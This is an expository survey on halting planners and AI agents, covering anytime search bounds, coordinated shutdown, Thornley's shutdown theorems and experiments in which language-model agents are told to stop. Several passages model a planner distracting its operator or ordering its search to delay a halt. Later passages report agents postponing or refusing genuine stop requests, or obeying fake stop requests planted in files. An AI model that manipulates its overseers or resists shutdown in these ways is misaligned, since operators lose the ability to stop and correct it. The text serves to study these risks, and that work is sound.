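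Sometimes an agent has to act before it can finish planning, such as boarding the first train before it has worked out the last connection. Coles and colleagues handle this by keeping the same open nodes in two lists. One is ordered by weighted A\*, with a weight of 5, to find a complete plan quickly. The other is ordered by the estimated chance that the search will fail to find a timely plan from each node, assuming the agent has already carried out the actions leading to it. The planner alternates between the lists when expanding nodes, so it also gathers information about actions it may soon have to take.

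When a planner takes an action, it in effect discards every plan that begins differently from its search. A deadline, such as a train's departure, can force it to act before it has proved that those plans are no better. Coles and colleagues warn that some actions are irreversible and that a bad choice can make the goal unreachable.

The method was tested on simulated factory robots with order deadlines, using 100 scenarios at eight simulated computer speeds. It was compared with the better version of a planner that waits for a complete plan.

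| Robots | Problems solved when acting early, out of 800 | Solved when waiting for a complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 602 | 591 |
| 2 | 258 | 108 |
| 3 | 117 | 24 |

Acting early helped most when there were more robots and therefore more plans to search. But with one robot and a computer that expanded 50 nodes per second, waiting solved 85 of 100 problems and acting early solved 31. Committing too early is one possible reason.

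An agent that acts before it has a complete plan is harder to stop well. If someone halts a delivery agent on its first train, it may not have found a way to reach the destination or to bring the parcel back. A designer could let the agent take an action only if it has a fallback from the resulting state, as in fail-safe driving, but finding fallbacks takes time, so the agent would miss more deadlines.

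### Halting a software agent

Software agents can have parts of a plan running in several places. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that produces a financial report by delegating data collection, document parsing and analysis to three other agents. Halting the delegating agent wouldn't by itself halt the other three.

Within a single agent, Perez distinguishes the model from the program that carries out its output. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and a program with access to the account sends it. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, each with its own limitation.

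| Where someone intervenes | Why the halt may be incomplete | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The program may still carry out instructions it has received | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The program may retry or find another route | Company deploying the agent |
| The program's server | Someone or something can restart the program elsewhere | Deploying company or cloud operator |
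| The model's servers | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent | Model provider |
| The computer chips | Export controls restrict buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Outside effects remain, and the logs may be damaged | Utility or data center |

In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared software repository, which Perez counts as another place to intervene. None of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed provides for halting an agent in several places at once. Perez also analyzed past AI incidents and found that when the system was agentic or the harm was physical, the technical ability to stop it was usually missing, rather than the legal authority.

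Suppose the agent converting the shop's records began at 2:00 a.m. and an operator halts the model at 2:12. By then the agent has closed the shop, converted the first batch and started the second on the database server. It has also asked another agent to email the customers and scheduled the shop to reopen at 2:25. After the halt, the second batch keeps running and the emails go out. At 2:25 the shop reopens with its old software, which can't read the new records. Switching off the database server would interrupt the second batch but wouldn't stop the emails.

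Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a "coordinated shutdown" for environments used to test AI agents. The environment records all work each agent starts, schedules or delegates, and the permissions involved. When a stopping condition is met, a controller uses these records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access.

The order of the shutdown steps matters. For example, an agent may have set up a program to start a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent, or the shutdown will trigger it. If the agent runs a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. After the shutdown, an independent verifier looks for remaining processes, pending tasks and access rights. In an emergency, this check should not delay the shutdown.

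Lu presents this as a design and reports no trials. The design relies on complete records. If some are missing, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

The shop example suggests what an acting system should have ready whenever someone halts it:

- A safe next action. At 2:12 this could be to cancel the second batch, keep the shop closed and restore the backup. A separate program should be able to start it without consulting the model, since the model may be the reason for the halt.
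- A record of what the system has done. The entries here would cover closing the shop and converting the first batch. The system should write each entry before it acts, because an entry for something that never happened is easier to check than a change nobody recorded.
- A list of what is still running or scheduled. This would include the second batch, the email task and the 2:25 reopening, with the permissions each one uses.

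With this information, the operator can also choose a partial stop, such as pausing the emails and letting the second batch finish.

The agent must not be able to alter any of these. Lu sets the same requirement for shutdown records and controls. Ordinary attackers have already targeted such safeguards. Perez describes malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, built to reprogram the controllers that would bring the plant to a safe state.

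No shutdown procedure can recall an email that has been sent. The agent can only avoid this problem by delaying irreversible steps until people have had a chance to object. In the shop's case, it could have sent the emails after a successful reopening without making the plan any worse.

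## When the planner can influence the moment it is halted

After every step of branch-and-bound, the value of the best possible plan lies between L, the value of the best plan found so far, and the upper bound U. Like the guarantee of a confidence sequence, this one holds whenever the search stops, whether a person, a timer or the planner itself stops it.

The planner can't make its error bound wrong by choosing when to stop. It may still have a reason to change the halting time, and it can do so without reporting anything false.

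### What a later halt is worth

Suppose the job robot's planner holds the plan of doing A and D, worth 52, and will find A and C, worth 65, in its next step. There is an even chance that the operator halts it before then. If the planner leaves the halt alone, its final plan is worth on average

0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 65 = 58.5.

Now suppose it can spend 1 to cut the chance of a halt to 1/10, perhaps by sending the operator a distracting message. The average becomes

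0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 65 − 1 = 62.7.

A planner that maximizes this average sends the message. It would do so as long as sending it lowered the average by less than 5.2 points, which is the 13-point improvement times the 0.4 reduction in the chance of losing it.

The example generalizes to any planner that keeps its best plan. Let q_t be the incumbent's value after step *t*, and let T be the halting time. The final plan's value is the starting value plus every improvement made before the halt. If the halting time doesn't affect the course of the search, the average is

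E[q_T] = q₀ + Σ (q_t − q_(t−1)) × P(T ≥ t),

where the sum runs over all steps *t* from 1 onward. No improvement is negative, so raising the chance that the search is still running at some step either raises the average or leaves it unchanged. The steady improvement that makes anytime algorithms useful therefore also makes a later halt at least as good as an earlier one for a planner that values only its final plan. (This is an inference from the definitions, and it applies to every anytime algorithm that keeps its best answer.)

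The formula also shows when a delay is worth most. For example, a contract planner on the doubling schedule would gain the whole difference between two plans from a tiny delay just before a run ends, but nothing from the same delay in the middle of a run.

Branch-and-bound limits how much a planner can gain by delaying a halt, unlike anytime algorithms without a bound. The incumbent's value L can never exceed the upper bound U, so a delay can gain at most U − L, the reported gap. With a gap of 4, a planner that values only its final plan has no reason to give up more than 4 units of value to avoid a halt, and with a gap of zero it has no reason to give up any. But this limit covers only one planning problem. If the operator's order would also end the agent's future work, the agent has more at stake than the gap measures.

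A system has an incentive to delay a halt only if it chooses among actions, has a model in which some of them affect the halt, and scores them by the final plan.

### Adding a cost of time

A planner that values only its final plan would search forever for tiny improvements. Designers usually prevent this by subtracting a time penalty from the plan's value, so the planner's preferred halting time is when the difference is largest. The table shows this halting time for a search whose incumbent improves quickly at first and then more slowly.

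| Minutes | Incumbent's value | Less 2 per minute | Less 5 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| 2 | 60 | 56 | **50** |
| 3 | 64 | **58** | 49 |
| 4 | 65 | 57 | 45 |
| 5 | 65 | 55 | 40 |

The best time to stop is after two minutes if each minute costs 5, and after three if each minute costs 2. The search should continue as long as the next minute improves the plan by more than the minute costs. If the operator's time is worth 5 per minute but the designer set the planner's cost at 2, the planner's objective will favor running a minute longer than the operator would like.

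With the right cost function, the planner and the operator agree about minute 2, but not about earlier halts. After one minute, stopping is worth 47 and continuing to minute 2 is worth 50, so the planner would still accept a loss of up to 3 to avoid a halt. An operator who halts it at that point probably has a reason that the cost function doesn't include, such as having noticed that the job list is wrong. Halts after minute 2 cause less trouble, because the planner can stop and return its plan without needing to provoke one.

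In practice nobody knows the curve in advance. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), by Hansen and Zilberstein, treats stopping as a dynamic programming problem in which progress is uncertain and checking on the search reduces the overall value. At each step, the value of the situation is the larger of the value of stopping now and the expected value of continuing. Suppose another minute of search reduces the overall value by 5 and is the last minute that could help. If it has a 30% chance of improving the plan by 13, the average gain is 3.9, so the system should stop. If the chance is 50%, the average gain is 6.5, so the system should continue.

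Earlier methods often needed statistics from more than a thousand solved problems. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes a system that instead fits a curve to the current search's progress, checking about every tenth of a second, and stops when no point on the projected curve is better than the present one. On travelling salesperson problems with 50 to 90 cities, it lost an average of 1.1% to 1.6% of utility, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for a method based on past problems. A version that looked only one step ahead, and so could stop too early when progress was temporarily flat, lost 14% to 37%.

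In these systems a separate process decides when to stop, but it bases the decision on results from the search. A planner that controls the search therefore has some control over when it is halted.

### Delaying a halt with true reports

Suppose the operator halts the four-job planner as soon as the gap is 5 or less. After expanding the root, the planner has two open nodes, with ceilings of 72 and 69. It can expand the 72 node next or leave it until last.

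| Expansions | Gap, highest ceiling first | Gap, 72 node last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first order triggers the halt after two expansions and the second after four. Every gap in the table is correct, and the planner could supply a valid certificate for each. The planner can delay the halt because the global bound is the highest ceiling on the list, so a single unexpanded node can keep it high. In a tree with a million nodes, the planner could expand most of the others before that one.

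The delay doesn't improve the plan in this example, because the planner has already found the best one. But it hasn't yet proved that the plan is the best, and a gap of 7 still allows for an improvement of up to 7.

An operator who saw the node order would find it hard to tell deliberate delay from a reasonable strategy, because many good search strategies delay improving the bound in order to find better plans. The operator could require a fixed order, which may slow the search, or set a time limit, which doesn't depend on the planner's reports.

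Commercial solvers also offer stopping rules that depend on the search's reported progress. *Plateau-based MIP stopping*, from AMPL's optimization software documentation, describes a rule that ends a search after a set time without worthwhile progress. A new incumbent restarts the clock if its improvement over the last incumbent that did so exceeds a tolerance, which is zero by default. Users can also let changes in the gap restart the clock, which can only make the search run longer.

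Suppose the clock allows 60 seconds. If the job planner goes straight to A and C, the search ends a minute later. If it instead finds plans worth 40, 42, 52, 54 and 65 in that order, each just before the clock runs out, the search lasts almost five minutes after the first plan. A tolerance of 5 would cut this to almost three minutes, because only the plans worth 52 and 65 would restart the clock. The slower planner prolongs the search only by looking in less promising places first, without hiding any plan it has found.

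The economics paper *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a similar conflict. A decision-maker chooses when to take an irreversible step, and a biased party chooses which tests to run and when. In one example, a regulator may recall a drug that its manufacturer would rather keep on the market. The manufacturer must disclose every test result, but it may choose not to run a test.

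If the manufacturer is strongly biased toward delay, it releases information a little at a time, just enough to keep the regulator from acting. The regulator ends up no better off than if the manufacturer had run no tests. If the bias is small, the manufacturer can credibly promise full disclosure later, and both sides benefit. A manufacturer biased toward early action reveals everything immediately, and may do worse than if it couldn't disclose anything.

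By analogy, requiring the planner to report truthfully doesn't ensure that its reports help the operator decide when to halt it. Whether they help depends largely on how far apart the planner's and the operator's preferred halting times are. The regulator in the model at least takes the manufacturer's bias into account, whereas an operator who always halts at a gap of 5 ignores the planner's bias.

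### When the best plan includes avoiding a halt

The designer of a capable planner may include the operator in the planner's model of the world. Plans can then include actions that affect when the planner is halted, and the search compares these plans like any others. In the first example, the planner can leave the operator alone, a plan worth 58.5, or send the distracting message, a plan worth 62.7. Branch-and-bound returns the second plan with a gap of zero, and its proof of optimality is valid.

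The harmless plan is now 4.2 short of the optimum. An operator who accepts only plans within 2 of the best would reject it and accept the manipulative one. In this setting, a small gap does not show that a plan is harmless, and a strict tolerance can rule out every plan that does not interfere with the operator. A longer search may make matters worse by finding a form of interference that a quick search would have missed.

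*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to spot this possibility before running the planner. The designer draws a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, and arrows from causes to their direct effects. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision's effect on X, taken by itself, changes expected utility under every optimal policy.

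In the example, the optimal decision is to send the message, which gives an expected utility of 62.7. If the message left the chance of a halt at 1/2 but kept all its other effects, expected utility would fall to 57.5. The planner therefore has a control incentive on the halt.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path

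decision → … → X → … → utility.

The first half of the proof shows that the incentive requires a path from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't change X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X can't change utility. The second half shows that whenever the path exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but a particular planner may not have one.

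When the halting time is set from outside, there is no arrow from the planner's decision to the halt. A later halt would still improve the final plan, so the halt has what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, but no available action can delay it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a companion paper, distinguishes the two cases by considering what a decision-maker would do if it were magically given control of a variable. When a planner chooses its search order under a gap-based halting rule, the path is complete: search order → reported gap → halt → final plan. This path remains even if the planner can't contact the operator.

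A designer can sometimes remove a path by changing the objective. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a recommender system that maximizes clicks has a control incentive on users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. That incentive disappears if the system instead maximizes the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions.

The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it depends on having the right diagram. If the designer forgets that the supervisor in the corridor goes to lunch at noon, the diagram won't show that the robot's route affects the stop button. The test also doesn't detect side effects. If the fastest round happens to reach the west end after noon, a robot will avoid the supervisor even when stops have no effect on its score. The robot then has no control incentive on the button, but the supervisor still gets fewer chances to press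 it.

### When it helps to gain time

Some planners have good reasons for changing how long they have to think, and they do so. A driver who isn't sure which exit to take may likewise slow down to look at the map. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), in *Planning Time to Think*, built this behavior into Slo'RTS, a planner that chooses its next action while carrying out the current one. Ordinary planners of this kind always take the faster of two routes to the same place, but Slo'RTS may take the slower one to get more time to plan before the next decision.

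Suppose a robot is approaching a junction. The left branch takes 20 minutes. The right branch takes either 10 or 32 minutes, with equal probability, and the robot needs more planning time to find out which. If it drives up at full speed, it has to decide without knowing. The right branch averages 21 minutes, so it goes left and takes 20. If it drives slowly, it loses 2 minutes but learns the length of the right branch in time. It then takes the better branch, for an average of

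2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 17 minutes.

Slo'RTS makes the same calculation with bell curves instead of two possible lengths. For each action, it predicts how far its cost estimates for the following choices might shift while the action is under way, then computes the expected cost of the best choice at that point. The longer the action takes, the more the estimates can shift.

Cserna and colleagues tested the rule on three artificial decisions. Slo'RTS chose the fast action when there was little uncertainty about either option, and also when both were uncertain but so similar that the choice hardly mattered. It chose the slow action when one option's value was fairly certain and the other might turn out much better. On maps that imitate a highway with irreversible exits, it reached the goal sooner than LSS-LRTA*, a leading real-time search algorithm, even though it drove more slowly before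 the exits.

In a causal diagram, slowing down before a junction looks much like delaying a halt, because both actions affect the value of the result through the time available for planning. But the robot's own motion sets the deadline at the junction, and Slo'RTS counts each lost minute against the goal it was given. A person sets the deadline in a halt order, possibly for a reason missing from that goal. A ban on every action that gains planning time would therefore forbid useful behavior. A narrower ban would have to specify which deadlines people set, which may be difficult when a robot slows down on its way to a checkpoint where an operator might stop it.

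### Thornley's first theorem

The examples so far involve planners that maximize an expected value. Thornley's First Theorem covers a broader class of agents, including some whose preferences no single number can represent. It concerns a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent has three options:

- *Leave* the shutdown button alone, so that people press it with probability g.
- *Prevent*, which lowers the probability to f.
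- *Cause*, which raises the probability to h.

These actions change only the probability that someone presses the button, not what happens if someone does or doesn't press it.

The theorem has six premises. A lottery here means a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
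2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses those predictions to evaluate the actions.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two futures differ only in whether the agent chose Leave, Prevent or Cause, it is indifferent between them. It may still care whether somebody presses the button.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally doesn't matter to it.
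5. **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what follows a press.

The agent treats each action as a gamble between a pressed future and an unpressed one, by Backward Induction. It has no preference for or against manipulation itself, by the third premise, so the three gambles differ only in their odds. It therefore favors the action that makes its preferred future most likely, by Better Chances. For the job planner, the pressed future is worth 52 and the unpressed one 65. If the probabilities of a press are 0.1 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.9 for Cause, the gambles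 are worth 63.7, 58.5 and 53.3.

A planner that maximizes the expected value of its final plan satisfies all six premises, as long as its objective doesn't penalize interference with the button. But the theorem doesn't show that agents must care whether somebody presses the button. Thornley's Second Theorem addresses that question for agents that can rank any two lotteries. Suppose such an agent finds facts, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. If a run can be short or long and can produce zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs.

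An agent that prefers an early shutdown could get people to press the button by deliberately behaving in ways they dislike, as Thornley points out in a later paper.

The planner that gave up 1 to send its message falls outside the First Theorem, because that sacrifice affects more than the probability of a press. Thornley's Third Theorem covers such sacrifices. Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step. Suppose it also doesn't mind whether it is shut down right after the first step or after a further step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and being shut down, so it would give up 50 facts now to stay on. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up, and useful agents usually need some patience.

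An agent's influence on shutdown can be desirable. In an online discussion of *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a commenter objected that people sometimes want an agent to protect their ability to press the button. Thornley agreed that an agent shouldn't always keep the probability of shutdown constant, but replied that the First Theorem covers only states where the agent can influence nothing else.

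An agent has to violate one of the theorem's premises to avoid its conclusion. Thornley finds most of them hard to give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction, for instance, wouldn't think even one step ahead. The third premise is the natural one to violate, since developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating its button.

Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on this training. The aversion might be too narrow. An agent trained not to block a person's path to the button might still mislead the person, build a decoy button, or ask another agent to intervene. The aversion might also be too weak. In the job planner's case, a penalty of 5 for sending the message is enough, because sending it gains the planner only 4.2 after its cost. But if the next plan were worth 165 instead of 65, the gain would be 44.2, and the same penalty would fail. For a single planning problem, a penalty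 larger than the optimality gap would always deter the planner, but an agent with open-ended goals may have no known limit on what it could gain.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. For comparison, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers eating it to dropping it, but prefers dropping it when its owner says to. The first preference is unconditional, and people who want to stop an agent need it to have the second kind, which is conditional on a request. Thorstad therefore adds a step to Thornley's setting, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

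The request can matter in two ways. One is as evidence. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, continuing is probably more dangerous than it had assumed. Suppose the job planner's objective also counts disasters, at −1,000 each, and a request raises its estimate of the chance of a disaster from zero to 2%. Continuing is then worth

0.98 × 65 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 43.7,

which is less than the 52 from stopping. Any chance above about 1.2% would tip the balance. All six premises still hold, but the theorem now predicts that the agent will help to cause its own shutdown.

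A request can also change what the agent's choice means. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences isn't indifferent between obeying a request and blocking the button after receiving one, so it violates the third premise, even if it doesn't object to manipulating the button when nobody has made a request.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a similar situation as a game. The human sends a message with their preferences over the agent's actions and whether they want it shut down, and the agent can block or cause the shutdown. The agent's payoff is how well it satisfies the human's preferences. Even for such a cooperative agent, the title lists three further requirements. The last, non-Archimedean utilities, are utilities in which some considerations take absolute priority over others.

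Defenders of the theorem can reply that an agent may misunderstand people's preferences or care very little about them. Thorstad accepts that this would answer the objection, but points out that it is an additional assumption that needs its own defense. Thornley does argue that it is difficult to make agents always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would be so unconcerned that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad responds similarly to Thornley's doubts about training, arguing that developers need to train in a specific aversion to button manipulation only if the agent would otherwise resist requests to stop.

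This objection seems strong against using the theorem in arguments about existential catastrophe, because Thornley's premises don't address what the agent would learn from a request to stop. It is weaker for ordinary planners. If an operator wants the server for another job, the request isn't evidence that the plan is dangerous, so stopping is still worth 52 and continuing 65. And if a planner's objective counts only driving time, a request to stop gives it no information about driving times, however good the operator's reasons are.

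The two effects of a request also lead agents to behave differently before anyone makes one. An agent that treats requests as evidence has no reason to prevent them. If it kept the operator from asking, the 2% chance of a disaster would remain, and the agent would continue at a value of 43.7 when it could have stopped at 52. But an agent that obeys requests only because it dislikes disobeying them gains 13 by making sure nobody asks, since it can then continue and get 65 without disobeying anyone.

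## How language-model agents behave when cut short or told to stop

Thornley's theorems start from an agent's preferences. Nobody writes down a language model's preferences, so researchers run experiments to see how it responds to a halt. They cut off its reasoning and examine the answer, or tell it to stop mid-task and record what it does next.

### An answer without an optimality gap

A language model generates text one token at a time, each based on the text before it. Developers train reasoning models to generate a reasoning trace, then a marker that closes the trace, then an answer. The program that runs the model can insert this marker early. The model then generates an answer from the reasoning it has so far, because an answer normally follows the marker.

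A language model composes its answer when it is halted, whereas branch-and-bound returns its incumbent, the best plan it has stored so far. The model's answer can therefore be worse than the one an earlier halt would have produced. It also has no proven optimality gap. Branch-and-bound can report a gap because it accounts for every plan it hasn't ruled out, while a reasoning trace typically covers only a few candidates.

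A trace can still contain a valid bound. The corridor robot has to reach room B, three minutes west, and room C, six minutes east. Going to the nearer end first takes 3 + 9 = 12 minutes, so no round can be shorter. A model could generate this proof, but a wrong argument can look just as convincing, so anyone who relies on the bound needs a way to check it.

### Cutting off the reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested models from five open-weight families, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral, on tasks ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They first recorded a model's full reasoning trace for each problem, then cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length.

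A hard interruption closed the reasoning trace and made the model answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning before the cut, as it should for an anytime algorithm. Among the exceptions, Magistral did slightly better on programming tasks when cut off late than when left to finish.

However, the model often kept reasoning after it was interrupted. When it was cut off early on hard problems, it sometimes continued to reason inside the answer, making the answer up to ten times longer than usual. Wu and colleagues also tried forcing the model to start directly in the required answer format. This tended to shorten answers in mathematics but made them less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the model often continued reasoning in the code's comments.

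A performance profile that counts only the tokens before the cut makes early halts look better than they are, because it leaves out the work the agent does afterwards. For a person who needs an answer now, the time until the answer is complete matters more than the time until the cut. A designer can limit the answer's length, but some of the accuracy may depend on the reasoning the agent does after the cut.

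A soft interruption was a request to answer faster that let the model decide how to comply. It reduced accuracy only slightly on easy tasks but by up to 30% on hard ones, and much of that loss came from runs in which the model ended its reasoning almost immediately. Requests made 90% of the way through sometimes led to longer output than no interruption at all.

Shorter reasoning doesn't solve these problems. When the experimenters prompted Qwen3-8B to reason in brief notes and cut it off 30% of the way through, its programming answers were still 6.3 times as long as without an interruption. On AIME, the model abandoned its reasoning in 13.1% of cases when asked to hurry at the same point, compared with 3.8% without the brief-notes prompt.

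### Training for a halt at any time

In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward a reasoning model for the answers it would give at several cut-off points, rather than only for its final answer as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They stop each trace after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, have the model generate four short answers at each point, and check the answers automatically.

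If all four cut-offs are equally likely, the training objective is the average of the four scores. A trace that supports a correct answer from 4,000 tokens onward scores 3/4, while one that supports it only at 8,000 scores 1/4. Ordinary training would score them equally. An interruptible version of PlanB&B would need a similar objective.

Qi and colleagues trained a small model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. At every thinking budget tested, up to 8,000 tokens, it was more accurate than a model trained with a standard method. Part of the gain came from other changes to the training, since a version rewarded only at the full 8,000 tokens also beat the standard method. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) adopts the same objective and looks for a better way to schedule the budgets.

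In theory, more reasoning should never lower average accuracy, because a longer trace contains the shorter one and a perfect summarizer could ignore the rest. Real models fall short of this, as GPT-oss-120B did in the trip-planning test by Zhang and colleagues. They found that it could help, without retraining, to add examples to the prompt that each paired a better and a worse piece of reasoning of the same length. The examples doubled GPT-oss-120B's average trip-planning score, to 76.7%, and raised its score at the largest budget to 79.5%, but its average on competition mathematics fell slightly, to 41.7%.

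*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee, which none of this training provides. Its program monitors a signal such as the model's confidence in its current answer. It stops the reasoning when the signal passes an upper threshold, or when the signal rises so slowly that the model seems unlikely to solve the problem. The thresholds are set on problems with known answers, so that the rate of harmful early stops stays below a target the user chooses.

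If the target is 5% for wrong answers accepted at the upper threshold, the rule should accept at most about 50 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The rule doesn't identify which answers are wrong, whereas an optimality gap of 4 limits the error of the current plan. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds. It covers only stops made by the rule, so the target rate may not hold if a person halts the model at another moment.

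According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), two recent stopping rules learned from models' internal activations come with no statistical guarantee. Early stopping can still work well in practice. In one experiment in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), accepting intermediate answers cut the average time on 768 questions from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, while correct answers fell only from 654 to 652.

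### Letting a solver supply the guarantee

Another approach is to have the language model propose a plan and a conventional program check it. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes an early example, LLM-Modulo, in which a plan validator finds errors in the model's plan and sends them back for another attempt. Within 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on block-stacking problems and 70% on logistics problems. *VeriPlan* (2025) similarly uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a plan obeys formal rules. These checks can show that a plan is valid, but not how far it is from the best one.

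A language model can also help inside a solver that already computes bounds. *LLM4Branch* (2026) uses language models to discover rules for choosing which variable to branch on. As with PlanB&B, a bad rule slows the search but leaves the bound valid. But if a model rewrites the problem itself, the bound may apply to the wrong problem. To address this, *FLARE* (2026) uses automated theorem proving to produce a certificate that a reformulated integer program is faithful to the original.

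Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, go further and have a language model write the admissible heuristic. The model also writes a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, and Lean, a proof assistant, checks the proof. The proof establishes two simpler facts:

- The heuristic is zero at every goal.
- No action reduces the heuristic by more than the action costs.

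Along any plan, the heuristic must fall from its starting value to zero, and each action can reduce it by at most the action's cost. The plan's total cost is therefore at least the heuristic's starting value.

One of the heuristics, for a lift that carries passengers, counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each different floor the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another from floor 3 to floor 2. The heuristic gives 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. If the lift can move between any two floors in one action, the best plan takes 7, because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice.

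The proof covers every task of the same kind, of any size, that meets some assumptions the planner checks before searching. With heuristics written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks optimally, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner.

LeanPlan runs A*, so it returns no plan if someone halts it early. But an anytime search such as Hansen and Zhou's could use the same heuristics, and would then have a proven gap as soon as it found a plan. In the lift example, a search that had just found the 7-action plan could report a gap of at most 1. (This combination is an inference from the two methods, and LeanPlan's existing proofs cover only its own search.)

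The search would still need a first plan to serve as its initial incumbent. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) studies programs written by language models that provably solve every task of a given kind. Such a program could supply that plan, and a heuristic like LeanPlan's could supply the bound.

### Telling an agent to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive a shutdown request during a task. They cut off recordings of software agents at some point in their work, inserted a request to stop, and had a model continue from there. The request had six versions, including a plain order to stop, a production emergency, a canceled task and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget.

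The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check, which showed whether the request came from the trusted operator. The experimenters ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with 21,000 tests in each of three settings. They counted a response as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or simply continued working.

| Setting | Non-compliant responses |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 0.8% |
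| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% |
| SWE-chat (recorded work with real developers) | 1.4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B was non-compliant in 0.9% of the SWE-bench tests but 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the agent could not check where the request came from. In a third set, they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task. The agent should ignore this fake request and continue. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

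| Model | Non-compliant, with signature check | Non-compliant, without check | Stopped for a planted request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check, a model that obeys most genuine stop requests tends to obey fake ones too. If anyone can halt an agent by leaving a sentence in a spreadsheet, the agent isn't safely interruptible, since an attacker could stop it halfway through a database conversion. With the check, designers can require an agent to obey genuine requests and ignore fake ones.

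### Doubting the request and putting the task first

An agent told to stop may continue because it doubts that the request is genuine, or because it accepts the request as genuine but puts its task first. A signature check can resolve only the doubt, so the two causes need different remedies. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22.0% put the task first. Most of the responses expressing suspicion came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 20.7% expressed suspicion and 25.8% put the task first.

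In 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent continued even after the check had confirmed the request, though some of these may be mistakes rather than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses, the agent agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing.

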